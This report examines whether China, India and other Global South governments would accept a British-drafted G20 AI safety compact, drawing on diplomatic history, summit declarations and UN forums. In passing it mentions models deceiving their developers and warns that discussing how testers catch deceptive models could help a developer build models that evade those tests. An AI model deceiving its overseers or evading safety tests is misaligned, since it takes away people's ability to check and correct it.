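*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) makes the fullest argument that Britain can work with China on AI safety. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, published it as David Lammy, then foreign secretary, arrived in Beijing. He argues that governments can cooperate without much trust where their interests clearly coincide. Neither Britain nor China wants a terrorist to use a model to build a biological weapon, or a model to deceive its developers once it is part of a power grid or an army.

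Much of Singer's evidence concerns the Chinese leadership. A major Communist Party decision of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety and linked it to national security. Xi and three senior advisers edited a study guide that repeated the point. Scientists from China and the West, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had also jointly proposed three projects:

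- plans for AI emergencies, with a way to bring national safety authorities together
- a framework for halting the development of models above certain levels of risk
- research on how to verify developers' own safety tests, for example through outside auditors

Singer ruled out British cooperation with China on subjects such as content rules, where Chinese law conflicts with free expression. He also wanted officials to vet technical exchanges in case they improved Chinese models.

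Chinese spokespeople now talk publicly about loss of control, so Singer has been right about Chinese interests so far. The third project is especially relevant to the compact because prominent Chinese scientists supported some kind of outside auditing. The scientists do not speak for their government, but they could help draft a version of the independent checks that Beijing would consider.

In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (July 2026), Cavanaugh and Singer argue that British AI companies, including chip designers such as Fractile, give Britain something to offer the United States and China in return for access to their technology. They also regard AISI as a major source of influence. These assets are probably worth more in Washington than in Beijing. Britain could not give China the results of its tests on unreleased American models, and selling advanced chip designs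 to China would alarm the Americans.

### The case against

Before the Bletchley summit, Liz Truss doubted that China would keep its agreements, and Hong Kong is the best example in support of her view. China signed a treaty with Britain in 1984 that guaranteed the territory's freedoms for 50 years after its return in 1997. In 2017 the Chinese foreign ministry called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance. Britain considers that China has repeatedly broken it since, which China denies. An AI agreement that China could break in secret would be even harder to rely on.

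Technical talks also carry a risk, because a detailed discussion of how testers catch deceptive models could help a developer build one that evades them. Officials can reduce this risk by discussing reporting forms and emergency contacts but not test methods, though the British side then has less expertise to offer.

The American reaction is a bigger obstacle. If AISI began working closely with Chinese testers, the United States might well ask American companies to withhold unreleased models from the institute again. Britain would then have gained a place in talks but lost its best evidence, leaving it with less to contribute.

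China has its own grounds for doubting Britain's independence from Washington. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply part of its 5G mobile network. The United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May, and in July Britain banned the company from the network and ordered its existing equipment removed by 2027. Britain had a technical reason, because the sanctions meant Huawei could no longer rely on American chip technology, but Beijing saw Britain break a promise after six months. But Britain has also acted against American wishes. In 2015, despite American objections, it became the first G7 country to apply to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China had founded. However, the bank needed Britain as a member and contributor, not as a drafter, and relations between Britain and China were much warmer then.

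On balance, it makes sense for Britain to talk to China about a short list of safety issues, starting with incident reports and terrorist misuse. The risks of such talks are manageable, and without them Britain would have to guess what China would accept. The talks would not persuade China that Britain is a neutral author.

### Signing, joining and letting Britain write

Whether China would accept a British text depends on what sort of acceptance Britain needs.

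China gives up little by signing a declaration. It supported the texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, though not the one ministers agreed in Seoul. China would probably sign a G20 declaration on AI if the text mentioned human control, the central role of the UN and help for developing countries, and avoided thresholds and inspections. Because the United States objects to global institutions, persuading it to accept the reference to the UN might be harder than persuading China to accept the rest.

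Joining a treaty is a more serious step, and China tends to wait until it knows what membership will require of it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which began as a British draft, opened for signature in 1972, and China joined in 1984. It waited seven years to join the Arms Trade Treaty. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has still not ratified it. British authorship seems to have mattered less in these cases than China's view of its own interests and of what the Americans were doing.

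Letting another state write the text is a separate matter, because the drafter makes many choices before anyone else can object. China accepts this for ordinary G20 declarations because members take turns, and China had its turn at Hangzhou in 2016. It has also accepted foreign drafters for binding rules. In 1992 the German diplomat Adolf von Wagner wrote the compromise text that became the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China signed the following January. But von Wagner chaired a committee with an agreed mandate, and Chinese diplomats had spent more than a decade in the negotiations. Britain has no such mandate for AI and has less than a year to negotiate.

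A finished text from London would also have an awkward precedent. Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanking on China in 1842, after the First Opium War, and Chinese schools teach it as the first of the "unequal treaties". That history would not stop China from signing a useful agreement, but it gives Chinese diplomats an easy argument against a text they dislike.

Britain could avoid much of this by giving China some of the drafting. In 2009 Britain worked from material that eight other G20 members had helped prepare. In early 2027 it could ask China to co-lead the work on incident reports with another member, ideally one that Washington trusts. China might refuse, or use the position to remove any requirement to warn foreigners. British officials would still learn more from China's first amendments than from another year of press briefings.

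## Would India and the wider Global South accept a British text?

India would probably accept a voluntary declaration on AI that it had helped to write, and so would most other developing countries in the G20. They would be much less likely to accept binding rules drafted by a few rich countries. The guardrails Burnham has published would also bring them little of what they have asked for, which is mainly computing power, training and money.

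### What India put in the New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India used it to move the discussion from frontier risk to economic development (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

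*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier". The endorsers "take note of" a charter on spreading AI resources and a collection of successful projects that other countries can copy. A short passage on security stresses technical solutions and voluntary measures by industry. The most useful item in that passage is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. The declaration does not address loss of control, risk thresholds or incident reports.

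The embassy's list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. They include Britain, the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and Kenya. Of the G20's 19 member countries, only Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye are missing. The list has just 12 of the African Union's 55 members, and Nigeria is not among them. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsers, so one or two of the missing countries may have joined later.

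Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it should have refused by the standard it had applied in Paris a year earlier, since the New Delhi text has even less on security. The most obvious difference is that the United States endorsed the New Delhi text. Britain's own endorsement makes it harder for Britain to reject similar wording in 2027. If India proposes a paragraph on access from the declaration for the Manchester Compact, Britain will already have agreed to that wording.

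### What do Indian officials say?

Indian ministers support human control of AI, but they nearly always add a condition about capacity. In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He added that for the Global South to take part, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps that exist today", as quoted in ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). Singh said the New Delhi summit had reflected these three principles, although none of them appears in its declaration. India may therefore be willing to accept more on safety than it asked others to sign in February.

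Prime Minister Narendra Modi similarly said at the G7 summit in June that the real test of AI was how much it empowered ordinary people, and he stressed child safety, according to Prokerala's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026). He also praised Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI, with its call for meaningful human control. But national sovereignty is one of the five parts of Modi's vision for AI, so a clause that let foreign experts inspect Indian developers would meet resistance.

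India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has spoken both for the Global South and for India as a rising technological power. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported that in New York in September he warned that AI must not create new divides, and that India urged developing countries to use their existing platforms to raise their concerns. In December he said AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). India's membership of the American-led Pax Silica fits the second speech better than the first. British negotiators should expect India to call publicly for universal access while privately negotiating its own.

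Indian policy on frontier risk is changing quickly. On 23 October the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warranted a law, months after the government had said it did not need a general AI law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but it had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

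The delay could help Britain. India is poorly placed to criticise another government for having no AI law. If British and Indian officials compared drafts in early 2027, the Indian law, the British law and the compact could all use the same definition of an incident. The two countries already have reasons to talk, having signed a trade agreement in July 2025 and announced a joint AI centre that October.

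India's record on rules written elsewhere is less encouraging. The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001, and countries outside Europe can join. India has not, and its officials have long given as one reason that it had no part in the drafting. Among other developing countries, Nigeria and Brazil joined in 2022, while South Africa signed in 2001 but never ratified. A British text on AI could easily get the same range of responses.

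### Africa, Brazil and the rest of the South

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, puts development first but also covers risks and calls for African countries to cooperate on rules. Spiniello's *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (2026) treats the strategy as a way for African governments to coordinate their positions before negotiations reach their final stages. Coordination matters in the G20, where one African Union seat represents 55 countries. If Britain waits until the autumn to show the African Union a text, the Union's officials will have little time to consult so many governments.

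At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, many African governments backed a plan for a $60 billion African AI fund. Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* that South Africa wanted the September 2026 UN General Assembly to commit countries to developing a global framework for AI. According to Kihaki in *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*, other African leaders have also been taking their digital development plans to the UN.

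South Africa has a particular reason to welcome the British presidency, because President Trump shut it out of the Miami summit. Its government has said it will return to the G20 once Britain takes over. During South Africa's presidency in 2025, the G20 launched an AI for Africa initiative to widen access to computing, skills and data. Britain could continue that initiative to show that it valued a Southern text that Washington had boycotted.

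Brazil has sought agreed language on AI in both the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Six BRICS members, including India, China and Indonesia, also belong to the G20. As G20 president in 2024, Brazil secured a leaders' declaration that recognised a role for the UN in AI cooperation alongside other forums. At the 2025 BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, it obtained a separate leaders' statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. President Lula da Silva said at the time that AI should not become the privilege of a few countries. A new presidential term starts in Brazil in January 2027, so Britain will have to check how much of this position Brazil still holds.

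Brazil's 2024 formula would be easier for Britain to reuse because it supports the UN without excluding the G20. The United States accepted the formula, though under President Biden.

Some governments in the Global South take a different view. Argentina has sided with the Trump administration in the G20, and Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Gulf states have the money and energy for large data centres, and mostly want a secure supply of American chips. These governments may object to the same clauses in a British text as Washington does, and a reference to the UN would not make the text more attractive to them.

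Developing countries in the G20 have also accepted a text that favours light regulation, the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology, which ministers agreed on in North Carolina in September. Prokerala's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the principles favour using each sector's existing rules and adding new regulation only where a technology raises novel issues. Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said all 20 countries had agreed, though the 20 probably did not include South Africa. A British drafter could argue that AI improving itself without human direction raises novel issues.

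### A seat for every government

The UN already runs the AI forum that most developing countries prefer. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it.

The panel's 40 members come from every region and do not represent their governments. More than 2,600 people applied. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology.

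That warning is close to the one in AISI's letter to Burnham. A British draft could therefore cite a UN source for its central claim, and a government that distrusts British testers would find it harder to object.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue gives developing countries equal standing but little power.

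| | UN Global Dialogue | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a seat | Every UN member | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| What it produces | A summary by the two co-chairs | A declaration that members negotiate |
| What a developing country can do | Speak and submit proposals | If it is a member, object to wording |
| Next main meeting | New York, May 2027 | Manchester, November 2027 |

Singh called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", but governments did not negotiate a binding text there. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it and wrote the summary. India or Brazil has far more influence over a text in the G20, where every member's objection counts.

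The G77 has more than 130 members and often negotiates alongside China. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva, calls the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that India made the same point and that Singh described the UN as the world's foremost platform for global agreement.

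But India also ran its own AI summit outside the UN, and both India and Brazil used their G20 presidencies to promote their own priorities. They want the UN to lead, but they also want to keep the advantages of a smaller group. Bangladesh and Peru have no seat in the G20, so the choice of forum matters much more to them.

### What would the guardrails give them?

The Geneva statements contain four demands that recur across the South, and the guardrails answer them poorly.

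| Demand | What governments and others have asked for | What the four guardrails offer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and skills | Permanent support for universities and regulators, with money to pay for it | Nothing |
| A voice in drafting | Influence before the largest economies settle the rules | Nothing |
| Attention to present harms | Safeguards against bias, and protection for children | Disclosure and outside checks, which could cover these harms |
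| A UN forum | A central role for the UN | Nothing |

Governments were the only group to rank the first demand, capacity-building, as their top priority in the more than 1,500 written submissions to the Dialogue, ITU reported. Most other groups put safety first. So Britain has natural allies among researchers and charities, but it will be negotiating with governments, which have a different priority.

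The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk becoming dependent on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own national data. It also says that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone", and many governments see the G20 as just such a group. Campaigners want more than training courses. In a joint statement summarised by CADE, they proposed a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries, named after the European physics laboratory.

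Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which partly meets the demand for capacity-building, but this offer is not part of the four guardrails. The G77 wants capacity-building to go beyond "isolated training activities" and to strengthen regulators, universities and research centres, so a few workshops in London would fall well short. The public-benefit guardrail, whose aim is AI "built for science and medicine", could support a clause on access, but the Prime Minister's Office does not mention poorer countries in describing it.

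The same guardrail could even reduce access if negotiators used it to discourage open release. A university in Dhaka could then lose a tool that a company in London could still buy. Such a clause would also be hard to reconcile with the New Delhi declaration, whose endorsers supported open-source applications "where appropriate".

The guardrails on openness and independent checks would help the Global South more than Britain has so far explained. Governments that cannot test models themselves gain the most from seeing others' results. If a model used by Kenyan hospitals began giving dangerous advice, a duty to warn affected countries would matter more to Kenya than to the United States. But Kenya would benefit only if it received the warning, and Britain's own cyber bill might limit such sharing to its European and Five Eyes partners.

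The G77 has also left room for a deal. In the same statement, it calls transparency, accountability and human oversight "essential" but wants concrete support so that every country can implement them. The South therefore agrees in principle with three of the four British guardrails, and the argument will be about who pays to implement them.

Early signs suggest that Southern governments will have little voice in drafting. According to Enikos's summary of Politico's analysis, Burnham wants to unite the rich countries around common AI standards. Burnham told MPs that Britain was not offering an approach everyone must adopt, according to Byrne. Southern governments will judge that assurance by whether they see the standards before Britain has settled them.

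### How much goodwill does Britain have?

Votes at the UN give some idea of Britain's standing. In November 2017 Britain's Christopher Greenwood and India's Dalveer Bhandari competed for the last open seat on the International Court of Justice. A judge needs a majority in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Council preferred Greenwood by 9 votes to 5, and the Assembly preferred Bhandari by 121 to 68. Britain withdrew its candidate on 20 November, which left the court without a British judge for the first time since it began work in 1946.

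Many of those governments were probably voting for India rather than against Britain. Still, the contest shows that Britain is much weaker where every country has one vote, and that it can give way to India without a lasting quarrel.

The General Assembly judged Britain more directly in May 2019, when it voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain leave the Chagos Islands within six months. Britain had separated the islands from Mauritius before granting it independence. Only Australia, Hungary, Israel, the Maldives and the United States voted with Britain. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to return the islands and keep the military base on Diego Garcia, and India welcomed it. After President Trump attacked the deal in January 2026, the British government delayed the bill it needed for ratification, which probably strengthened some governments' existing suspicion that Britain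 follows Washington.

These defeats were about colonial history and privilege, and they do not predict how governments will vote on every subject. Nineteen months after the Chagos vote, a large majority supported the British resolution on behaviour in space. Southern governments seem willing to vote for a British text when they like its content.

Money is a bigger problem than old disputes. Britain cut its aid from 0.7 percent of national income to 0.5 percent in 2021. In February 2025 Keir Starmer announced a further cut to 0.3 percent in 2027 to pay for defence. The second cut, worth about £6 billion a year, takes full effect in the year Britain will be asking developing countries to support its compact.

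Britain has spent some of its remaining aid on AI. It contributed £38 million to the £80 million programme for Africa that it announced with Canada and other partners at Bletchley. The programme's aims included AI laboratories at eight or more African universities, help for at least ten governments with their AI rules, and tools for speakers of 46 African languages. At the New Delhi summit, Britain also announced a plan for a computing hub at the University of Cape Town.

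These projects match what the G77 has asked for, and British diplomats can cite them. But the whole £38 million is less than 1 percent of what the latest aid cut will save in a year, and an African finance minister is more likely to notice the cut.

### What would change the answer?

Money has brought reluctant developing countries into an agreement before. China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer because they expected the substitutes to cost too much. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

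An AI fund would have to pay for something different, because few developing countries have frontier developers to restrain. It could pay for computing time, testing in local languages and staff to handle incident reports. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in New Delhi for a global AI fund of $3 billion. Britain cannot pay for much of that while it is cutting aid, but it could ask the richer G20 members and the AI companies to contribute. It could also reserve some time on its Isambard-AI supercomputer for researchers from developing countries, which would cost little and directly address the demand for computing.

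Co-authors would help nearly as much, provided they join before the first draft. Britain should ask India first, because India can bring in the New Delhi declaration and is writing its own rules at the same time. Britain could offer to put AISI's testing software in the Trusted AI Commons, so that part of the compact's annex would rest on an Indian project. But India alone could not speak for Africa or Latin America. Argentina, Costa Rica and Kenya helped write the Arms Trade Treaty, and Britain needs a similar spread of countries. South Africa and Brazil are the natural candidates in the G20.

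India might decline a British text. It has little to gain from appearing as the junior partner in a British project, and it weakened the coal wording at the climate summit Britain hosted. India would find the text easier to accept if Britain let it lead a working group and present the group's result.

Observer seats are easier to offer than full membership, but less valuable because observers have no formal say. Britain could offer them to the chair of the G77 and a few smaller countries. Some governments cannot afford to attend, and in April the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could take part in the UN Dialogue. Britain should also pay for travel to its own meetings, and send drafts to observers and members at the same time.

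Taking the text to the UN would meet the demand that the other changes do not address, but it would risk losing the United States. Britain would also need India, Brazil and the other Southern members to vote for the text in the General Assembly, where the G77 holds more than two-thirds of the seats, whereas at Manchester it needs them only not to object.

The Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about six months before the Manchester summit, is the best opportunity to begin. Britain could present a working draft at the Dialogue without asking the Assembly to adopt anything. Governments that have no vote in the G20 would criticise the draft, and British officials would have to read many comments. But countries such as Bangladesh and Peru would see the text while Britain could still change it.
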